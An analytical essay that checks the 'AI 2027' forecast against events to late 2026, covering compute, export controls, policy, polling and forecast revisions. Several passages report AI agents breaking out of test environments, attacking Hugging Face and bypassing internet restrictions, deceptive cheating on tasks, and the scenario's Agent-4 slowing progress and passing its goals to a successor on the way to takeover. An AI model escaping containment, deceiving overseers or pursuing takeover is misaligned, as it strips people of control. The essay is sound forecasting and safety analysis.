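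The forecast of a six-month gap was good, though not especially bold. The better test comes in 2027, when the scenario has China narrowing the gap to two months with the help of stolen weights and pooled chips. If China has neither, the AI Futures Project's reasoning implies that the gap should widen.

### The same share by a different route

The scenario's footnotes break down the chips that China gains between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

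| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | About 1 million | 250,000 |

In the scenario, China's stock of AI chips doubles from 1.5 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. At a steady rate of growth, it would have reached 2.1 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The two totals match closely, but this is partly luck, because Epoch's range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

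China's share of the world's compute is similarly uncertain. The compute forecast for a later scenario about Europe cites an Epoch estimate of 11.5%, measured in gigawatts. Measuring power overstates China's share, because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Tao cites another Epoch estimate of roughly 15%. She also cites a figure of 788 exaflops in June 2025 from a Chinese industry conference. That equals about 790,000 H100s, about half of the scenario's 1.5 million. Part of the difference may be chips outside the country, since Dean also counted many in Malaysia and Singapore that he thought Chinese companies were using.

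The scenario probably relied too heavily on Huawei. Epoch reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 910-series chips in 2025, and making 2 million in the year to mid-2026 would have required about five times that rate. So if the total was right, more of it must have come from Nvidia, legally or illegally.

Trade records suggest that some smuggling goes through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Dean's cost of $25,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for 80,000 to 130,000 of them. The gap can therefore account for only part of Epoch's 660,000.

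### From the H20 to the H200

The scenario assumes that America keeps its export controls but enforces them badly. The White House tightens them in August 2027, once it understands what is at stake.

Actual US export policy tightened and then loosened. Days after the scenario came out, the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer the government agreed to let sales resume, although Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking a share of the revenue.

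The assumption of weak enforcement has held up well, judging by Epoch's smuggling estimates, but the assumption about legal sales has not. The scenario counts each legally imported chip as a quarter of an H100, but in Dean's own table an H200 is as fast as an H100. If China's million legal imports in the scenario had all been H200s, its stock in mid-2026 would have been 3.75 million H100-equivalents instead of 3 million, and its share of the world's compute about 15% instead of 12%. The number of H200s that have reached China therefore matters more than the permission to sell them, but that number is hard to establish.

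The AI Futures Project estimated that US export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, these figures mean that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute. The project thought strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later, but that under weak enforcement a slight lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

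Export controls have been looser than in the scenario, which should narrow China's lag, but the merger it predicted has not happened, which should widen the lag. The forecast for the lag may have been right partly because these two errors have opposite effects.

### A hotline without a threshold

In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments are not talking to each other about AI in 2026. In reality, they had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for defusing serious incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S.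 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face could fit Triolo's example but probably not the kind of harm Chan described.

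Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even then, warnings might be slow, because a government can't pass on what a company hasn't yet worked out. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack eight days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established, according to a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent said the two countries were setting up the warning channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The report doesn't mention a meeting, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

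In the scenario, American officials only begin to consider an AI arms-control treaty in August 2027, and Chinese overtures lead nowhere. The real governments agreed on a dialogue and warning channel in September 2026, almost a year earlier, but these are much more modest than a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is near enough to America in AI to believe it can catch up.

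## Public opinion, protest and government response

*AI 2027* predicts that in late 2026 Americans will stop expecting the AI hype to blow over and start arguing about how big AI will be. Many fear for their jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Opinion worsens through 2027. By July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35%, and in a footnote Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the rating falling towards −40% in August. In October someone leaks the safety researchers' memo about Agent-4, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

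| Date in the scenario | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | People stop expecting the hype to fade | Probably right, but an easy prediction |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Needs an independent crowd count |
| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense contracts directly with OpenBrain | Happened over a year early, then turned into a public dispute |
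| July 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval is −35% | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | 20% name AI as the most important problem | Not yet due; under 1% at the end of 2025 |

The scenario gives no number for its claim that Americans stop thinking "maybe the hype will blow over," and most may never have thought so. In one poll from around the time the scenario came out, only 21% thought people were exaggerating AI, while 36% thought people were making too little of it. Investors were less sure that the hype would last, and worries about circular financing helped push technology shares down in November 2026.

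### Disliked by half, named by almost nobody

The authors' worst grade in August 2026 was for the public salience of AI. The survey behind it is almost certainly Gallup's monthly poll, in which Americans name, without a list to choose from, the country's most important problem. Gallup sorts the answers into groups, including the advancement of computers and technology. The forecasting site Metaculus uses nearly the same words in a question about January 2028, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025).

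The scenario's 20% for AI would be a high share for any issue. Commenters on Metaculus point out that people may name more than one problem, yet immigration gets only 14%, inflation 9% and democracy 5%. All technology issues together get less than 0.5%.

Dislike of AI is far more common. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. At the end of 2025, 0.625% named technology as the top problem. If all of them were among the concerned half, then

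0.625% / 50% = 1.25%,

so about one concerned person in 80 put technology first. In the scenario, 60% disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027 and 20% name AI in October, which is one in three. Worrying about a technology isn't the same as disapproving of a company, but the comparison shows where the prediction is bold. Dislike has to grow only a little. The big change is in how many people who dislike AI care about it more than about prices, immigration or the government.

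*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low compared with others. Politicians respond more to what voters want when voters think the matter is important, so a senator can ignore a policy with broad support if hardly anyone will base their vote on it.

The size of the error depends on the path a grader assumes, because the story gives a salience figure only for October 2027, when it reaches 20%. If salience began at 0.5% in April 2025, a straight line to 20% reaches about 11% by August 2026, while steady percentage growth reaches only about 3.6%. If salience stays flat until the leak, the predicted figure for August 2026 is still 0.5% and there is no error. The authors evidently expected an earlier rise, since they called this their biggest predictive error.

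Their doubts about the measure are reasonable. A poll that asked people how much AI would affect their vote would probably pick up growing concern sooner. But the scenario uses "the most important problem", so its October 2027 prediction has to be graded on that measure. The August grade came less than four weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, so the survey may have been too early to show any reaction.

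Metaculus forecasters used to agree with the scenario. In August 2025 they estimated that technology's share would be 19.3% in January 2028. By July 2026 their estimate had dropped to 11.7%, but even reaching that would require the share to rise more than twentyfold in a year and a half. An increase that large would probably take a shock, such as the leak in the scenario.

### Protest, data centres and the midterms

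A protest of 10,000 people needs much less public concern than the scenario's later poll figure. America has about 270 million adults, so 0.5% of them is 1.35 million people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those would have to turn up. Turnout also depends heavily on organisers, a date and cheap buses, so the size of a protest would be weak evidence of whether the wider public had changed its mind.

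The forecast specifies a place, a size and a target. A grader should therefore exclude marches in other cities and general anti-government protests where some people carry signs about AI. Attendance estimates from organisers aren't enough, because organisers have an obvious reason to round up. Adding several smaller protests together would also change the prediction.

The protesters in the scenario are worried about jobs. People may oppose data centres for other reasons, such as noise or higher electricity bills, and some of them may use AI happily. If they answer Gallup's question with "the cost of living", their campaign won't raise the share of respondents who name AI. The late-2026 chapter has AI using 2.5% of America's power capacity but doesn't mention local resistance to the buildings. This is a gap because, unlike a bad approval rating, a county's refusal of a building permit can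 directly delay the installation of OpenBrain's chips.

The chapter also skips the midterm elections of November 2026. The Democrats made strong gains, but so few people named technology as the top problem that the result alone is not evidence that AI affected who won any seat. The timing of METR's report on Anthropic is a small indication of how AI competed for attention. According to Mother Jones, the report, which alarmed many safety researchers, came out two days after the vote, when the midterms dominated the news.

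In the scenario, many legislators, "especially those in the opposition party", make stopping AI their top priority in October 2027. The elections could make that a little more plausible by strengthening the opposition, provided its members come to care about the subject.

### The Pentagon and its two suppliers

AI 2027 predicted a slow, undramatic start to military work. In the scenario, the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research under a flexible type of contract, but bureaucracy delays everything. OpenBrain announces the contract but says little about it. Kokotajlo and Lifland weren't confident about the type of contract and chose one to make the story concrete.

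Anthropic's Pentagon contract came in July 2025, well over a year before the matching prediction's date of late 2026. FutureSearch lists that prediction under early 2026, which shortens the gap.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions from its models. In February 2026 the company received a "supply chain risk" label, which the government normally reserves for firms with links to foreign adversaries. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Rita Lin, the federal judge who blocked the designation, called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

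FutureSearch noticed that the Defense Production Act also appears in the scenario. In August 2027, the scenario's White House draws up a plan to use the Act to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The plan is meant to concentrate chips in one company, whereas the Pentagon wanted to change which tasks one company's model would carry out.

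The other companies in the scenario are too far behind to be much use to the government, so officials and OpenBrain need each other. The real Pentagon had another supplier in OpenAI, which expanded its own contract and accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. FutureSearch thought this made OpenAI the better match for OpenBrain, whose relations with the government are friendly at first. It also shows a weakness in relying on one company's principles, since another supplier with a similar model may do the work that the first one refuses.

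The courts mattered more than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. In a footnote on why only the executive branch can stop OpenBrain, they dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president. Lin had ruled against the administration by April, about two months after the designation. Her ruling protected an AI company from the government, though, and a court might be slower to restrain a company that the government supported.

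### A voluntary accord and the first state rules

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had rejected AI guardrails altogether.

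In the scenario, the White House starts to take AI this seriously in February 2027, when AI rises from fifth to second on its list of priorities. The administration adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract and, after Agent-2 is stolen, puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. The accord came about five months earlier but gives officials much less control.

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). State laws appear in the scenario's footnotes only as something the White House could override as a favour to OpenBrain.

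Congress had held hearings but left the main questions open. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. The subcommittee's remit is disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which suggests that AI was not yet a top concern for everyone in Congress. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz was still reporting calls by senators for action on AI. He also reported a new national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The policy is a useful defence against the bioweapons that the scenario's public models could help amateurs design, but it regulates suppliers of genetic material, not AI companies.

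Outside auditing still depended mostly on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to bank examiners. Mother Jones argued that the comparison was too favorable because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't decide how much its examiners see. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of the METR report, who declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

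### Companies ask to go slower

In the scenario, OpenBrain's losing rivals call for regulation in July 2027 to slow it down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support and they are too late. In reality, leading companies asked for regulation in September 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

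Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

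They agreed most readily on the least demanding step. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. Coordinating on speed is harder because companies need a common measure of it that they can't easily manipulate. In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity for this.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in response to agents that had broken out of tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at new releases for two weeks, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

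OpenAI stopped more work in September, after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. It announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mowshowitz noted that it had released Astra 6.2, a better model, by late November. OpenAI may have fixed the problems by then, but the pause delayed a new release for customers by only a few weeks.

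These pauses are evidence against the simplest picture of a race, in which fear of losing keeps every company from ever pausing. They are weaker evidence about what a company would do when a pause would set it back much further. At the scenario's research uplift for early 2026, a company that pauses for two weeks loses about three weeks of progress at its speed without AI. In September 2027, with an uplift of 50, it would lose about two years. Anthropic had also weakened its formal promise before it paused anything. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

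The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, is now trying to change the events it forecast. On 5 August, five weeks before Amodei's essay, it published its own proposals for American regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues persuade the government to slow AI down, they will welcome the result even though it will make their 2027 dates look less accurate.

### Public arguments, private evidence

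*AI 2027* doesn't depict full secrecy until January 2027, so open argument in 2026 doesn't contradict its timeline. But a footnote places the start of the gap between private and public knowledge in 2026. OpenBrain discovers that its models are dangerously good at AI research and gives this as a reason not to inform the public. Anthropic did nearly the opposite when it let METR measure how much AI was speeding up its research and publish the conclusion. This departs from the story more clearly than the pauses do.

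People close to the companies have also spoken openly about their fears. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all and described himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones, which collected these remarks, called the six-month fear an outlier among people who worry about AI takeover, and noted that those people are a small circle who often know one another well.

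OpenAI then published evidence on the other side, finding only a small increase in how fast its own models were improving on a measure similar to METR's. Mother Jones considered OpenAI's data richer than what METR could release about Anthropic. Anyone could read both sides in November 2026. In the scenario, a committee of executives and officials hears this kind of dispute eleven months later, in October 2027, after most of the work has happened in secret.

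They couldn't check both sides because Anthropic had redacted so much. A milder form of the scenario's secrecy is therefore still possible, in which the public knows that a company's research is accelerating but not how, or how dangerous the newest model is. FutureSearch expected people to learn about the most dangerous capabilities through leaks, but so far they have learned about them mainly from the companies and, in the case of the July attack, from the victim.

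Openness could also make the scenario's public backlash less likely. The October 2027 leak causes such anger partly because nobody outside has heard of Agent-4. People who are warned gradually may never be as shocked, and they may stop listening. In the race ending, Americans in December 2027 remember earlier warnings of disasters that never came and dismiss the people who are still worried about Agent-5.

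## What early accuracy says about the later stages

AI 2027's good record on revenue and computing power doesn't necessarily make the takeover it predicts more likely. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that it seemed wrong to dismiss such scenarios after so many correct early predictions, but acknowledged that those predictions had been the easiest to verify. A correct prediction is weaker evidence for the scenario if people who reject the scenario expected the same thing.

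Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. For an observation E,

new odds = old odds × P(E | scenario) / P(E | rival view).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under the scenario divided by its probability under a rival view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the scenario a 20% chance and a slower rival view an 80% chance, which are odds of 1 to 4. If a benchmark score had a 90% chance under both views, the ratio is 1 and the scenario's probability stays at 20%. If an observation had a 60% chance under the scenario and a 20% chance under the rival, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises them to 3 to 4, which makes the scenario's probability 3/7, or about 43%.

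A second observation of that strength would raise it to 69%, but only if the two observations are independent. Anthropic's revenue and its faster research may both come from one very good coding model, and giving each full weight would then count the same evidence twice.

### Rivals who expected much the same

The best-known rival view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread gradually. In July 2025 members of both camps attended a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. In a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still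 couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

High OSWorld scores and the unpopularity of ChatGPT agent therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't think a new breakthrough should make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their position is consistent, but it means most capability forecasts can't test their view. Two exceptions are their predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

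They also named results that would count against their view. They would consider it a failure if strong AGI, as capable as top humans at virtually everything, arrived within a decade. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. ChatGPT agent didn't meet that standard in 2025, but AI 2027 had also predicted unreliable assistants for that year.

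The programmer Taylor Lunt published a more direct challenge in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He expects no meaningful AI self-improvement by the end of 2027, no large speed-up of software projects, and broad agreement that language models are reaching a plateau. He thinks the models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the unconscious search for new connections that produces jokes and scientific ideas. One reason he gives is that the models pass information through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) for each piece of text, then lose most of their working state.

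Recent results in mathematics challenge that argument. In November 2026 Mother Jones reported that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. If the proof is correct, either shallow thinking can achieve much more than Lunt believed or the models do more than shallow thinking. The deadline for most of his predictions is still a year away.

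Some forecasts were bolder than AI 2027's, including Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test. Redwood thought it was unlikely to come true and wished Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions. Evidence of very fast progress could support Anthropic's forecast more than AI 2027's, so comparing AI 2027 only with slower forecasts can give it too much credit.

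The table sorts AI 2027's domains by how well they separate it from the slower views.

| Domain | Record by early December 2026 | Power to separate the views |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and agents | Scores on time or late; few users for assistants | Low: Narayanan and Kapoor expected much the same |
| Computing power | Total capacity roughly on schedule | Low: Lunt called the compute forecast basically reasonable |
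| Hacking | Roughly on schedule | Low: slow effects are compatible with fast gains in skill |
| Jobs | Fewer young people in exposed jobs; cause disputed | Low until the cause is clearer |
| China and public opinion | Mostly missed | Low: the misses say little about whether AI can speed up its own development |
| Misbehaviour | Deceptive cheating came early | Medium: it counts against Lunt, who expected nothing "particularly scary" |
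| Revenue | Ahead | Medium: Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow adoption but gave no figure |
| Research uplift | Ahead, if METR's central estimates are right | High |

Even research uplift distinguishes the two views less clearly than it seems to. In the joint essay, both camps agreed that partial automation of AI research would speed up progress before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". The scenario's overall speed of 1.45 at the end of 2026 fits that description, and the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived for Anthropic arguably does too. The 1.7 figure does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's separate claim that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI.

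The views differ most over what happens next. In AI 2027 the speed of progress keeps rising, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the AI, such as a shortage of real-world data, to limit it. If Anthropic is still at about twice its old speed in late 2027, and has not slowed down on purpose, that will favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But that result could also be consistent with AI Futures Project's view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025, gave a range of 2 to 10 years for the start of the self-improvement loop, or as late as 2035.

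Both sides will also have to agree on what counts as self-improvement. *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Brin was describing researchers and models working together, which is much less than a loop that runs without people. The post also reports that OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement.

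### How the authors' dates moved

The milestones in the authors' forecasts changed over time, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. The Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. It is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
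|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

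In 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its dates later because it had improved its model and progress was slightly slower than it expected. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the change in January 2026 as a delay to a "doom timeline" and quoted Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". But the median dates had moved more than the most likely year. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo.

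A small change in a forecaster's beliefs can move the median a long way. In his and his colleagues' August forecasts, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. He therefore put 40% of his probability in the 31 months before the median and another 40% in the four decades after it. Shifting 10 percentage points from after the median to before it would bring the median forward by about eight months, while the opposite shift could push it back by years.

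Kokotajlo and colleagues had several independent reasons for their April 2026 revision. They cited faster growth in time horizons and Claude Code's annualised revenue, which was more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were standing by even earlier forecasts.

In August the authors moved slightly earlier again and relied most on coding uplift. In its simplest version, their method takes the current uplift u, the uplift U that an Automated Coder would provide, and the number of months d in which uplift minus one doubles:

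months to go = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's best guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing d to 3.5, the doubling time in months calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027. Changing u to 1.04, the uplift Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound, gives spring 2030. Uncertainty about uplift alone can move the date by about two years.

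In their August post, Lifland and his colleagues also admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their numbers before seeing the results, though Lifland had already seen the simple model's results when he chose his numbers for uplift. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the full model understated the uncertainty and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

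### One report and a jump in the forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was their biggest source of evidence.

They tried several ways of extrapolating from the new data.

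| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Current growth in AI's research judgement continues | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in staff productivity continue | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of tasks at Anthropic continues | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

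Most of these results depend on data from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also moves later if the model must match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because research uplift would then grow more slowly than in a typical run that matches the November estimate. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

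Under Bayes' rule, a less reliable measurement should change beliefs less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance under a slow view of AI progress and a 40% chance under a fast one. If the measurement is perfect, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a person who gave the fast view a 20% probability should raise it to 71%. But if an assessment like METR's would show such a speed-up 20% of the time even when there wasn't one, that result had a 23% chance under the slow view and a 52% chance under the fast one. The person should then raise the probability of the fast view to only 36%.

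OpenAI's more modest result for its own models is one reason to doubt the measurement. Naam cites another: in an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR had far better access to Anthropic than the economists did and was confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but readers can't check its reasons.

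Forecasts based on time horizons have a similar weakness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a 50% horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 is more than 17 months of progress, so a different choice of tasks could move a forecast by over a year.

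Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and thought others were only making changes they should have made months earlier. By Mowshowitz's account, Paul Christiano goes further than the scenario's authors. He sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

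FutureSearch moved its Superhuman Coder forecast much less, to 2031, but that forecast dates from April and doesn't account for METR's report. Its reviewer still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress. Even so, FutureSearch considered later parts of the story more likely because of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and the hacking ability of Mythos. Mythos is reasonable evidence that companies will hold back other dangerous models. The Pentagon dispute could easily have happened without a takeoff, so it is little evidence of whether one is coming.

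The November shift to earlier dates was right, since the reported acceleration had been so unlikely under the August model. But "likely in 2027" is probably too confident while the main evidence comes from one company and remains mostly secret. Mowshowitz's estimate of somewhat under half is easier to defend.

### Takeoff, misalignment and control

The scenario's takeover requires more than a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Takeoff must also be fast, and the resulting systems must be misaligned and able to take control. The early predictions mainly test the conditions for a takeoff.

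Takeoff speed depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland told AXRP that the most important unknown was how quickly this ability improves as AI becomes more capable, and that almost nobody had publicly studied it. In August Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste problems with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations that METR's researchers considered useless. Running the same test of taste on successive models would provide much better evidence about takeoff than another year of revenue figures.

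The authors are less sure of a fast takeoff than the story suggests. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance of more than about ten. In August the authors also slowed the takeoff in their forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from most improvements in its methods. So even if an Automated Coder arrives on the scenario's schedule, superintelligence could still come years late.

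Both camps agreed in 2025 that nobody had solved misalignment and that tests would often miss it. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation, so it is only weak evidence for one camp over the other. AI 2027 makes the stronger claim that a much more capable system will have lasting goals of its own and pass them on.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, objected that if people find alignment hard, Agent-4 should find it hard to align its successor too. Lifland replied that in the story Agent-4 holds back progress to gain time, and probably puts at least a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the problem as people did. Copying existing goals may also be easier than instilling different ones. Researchers could begin to test this by letting one model train another and checking which traits carry over, including traits nobody asked it to pass on.

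The camps disagree most clearly about control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. AI 2027 argues that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The July agents broke out of their test environment, but Hugging Face shut them out within days. Their containment doesn't settle what a far more capable system could do. No forecast for 2025 or 2026 tests the part of the scenario in which the AIs spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories so that they can survive without people.

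An AI takeover could happen without the human extinction that ends the race branch. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

### Multiplying the steps

Lunt objects that AI 2027 depends on a long chain of guesses, each of which adds uncertainty until the conclusion is worthless. He admits that he didn't read all 193 pages of supporting research, but he did examine the takeoff forecast. In that forecast, one step would take people 19 years without AI's help, but about nine months with AI researchers working 25 times as fast. Lunt asks why the 19 years couldn't be one month or a thousand years, and why the speed-up couldn't be 2.5 times instead of 25. If the step needed three times as much work and the speed-up were a third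 as large, it would take almost seven years.

He is right that these inputs are mostly judgement. But uncertainty about how long each step takes widens the range of possible dates in both directions without making a takeoff impossible. Lifland's long tail for takeoff partly reflects that wider range.

Multiplication matters more for the claims that must all be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 50% chance, misalignment has a 50% chance if there is a fast takeoff, and a takeover has a 50% chance if both happen. Then

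0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If early evidence raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 80% and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the product of all three rises only to 20%. This is a good reason not to treat a correct prediction about research uplift as direct evidence of a takeover.

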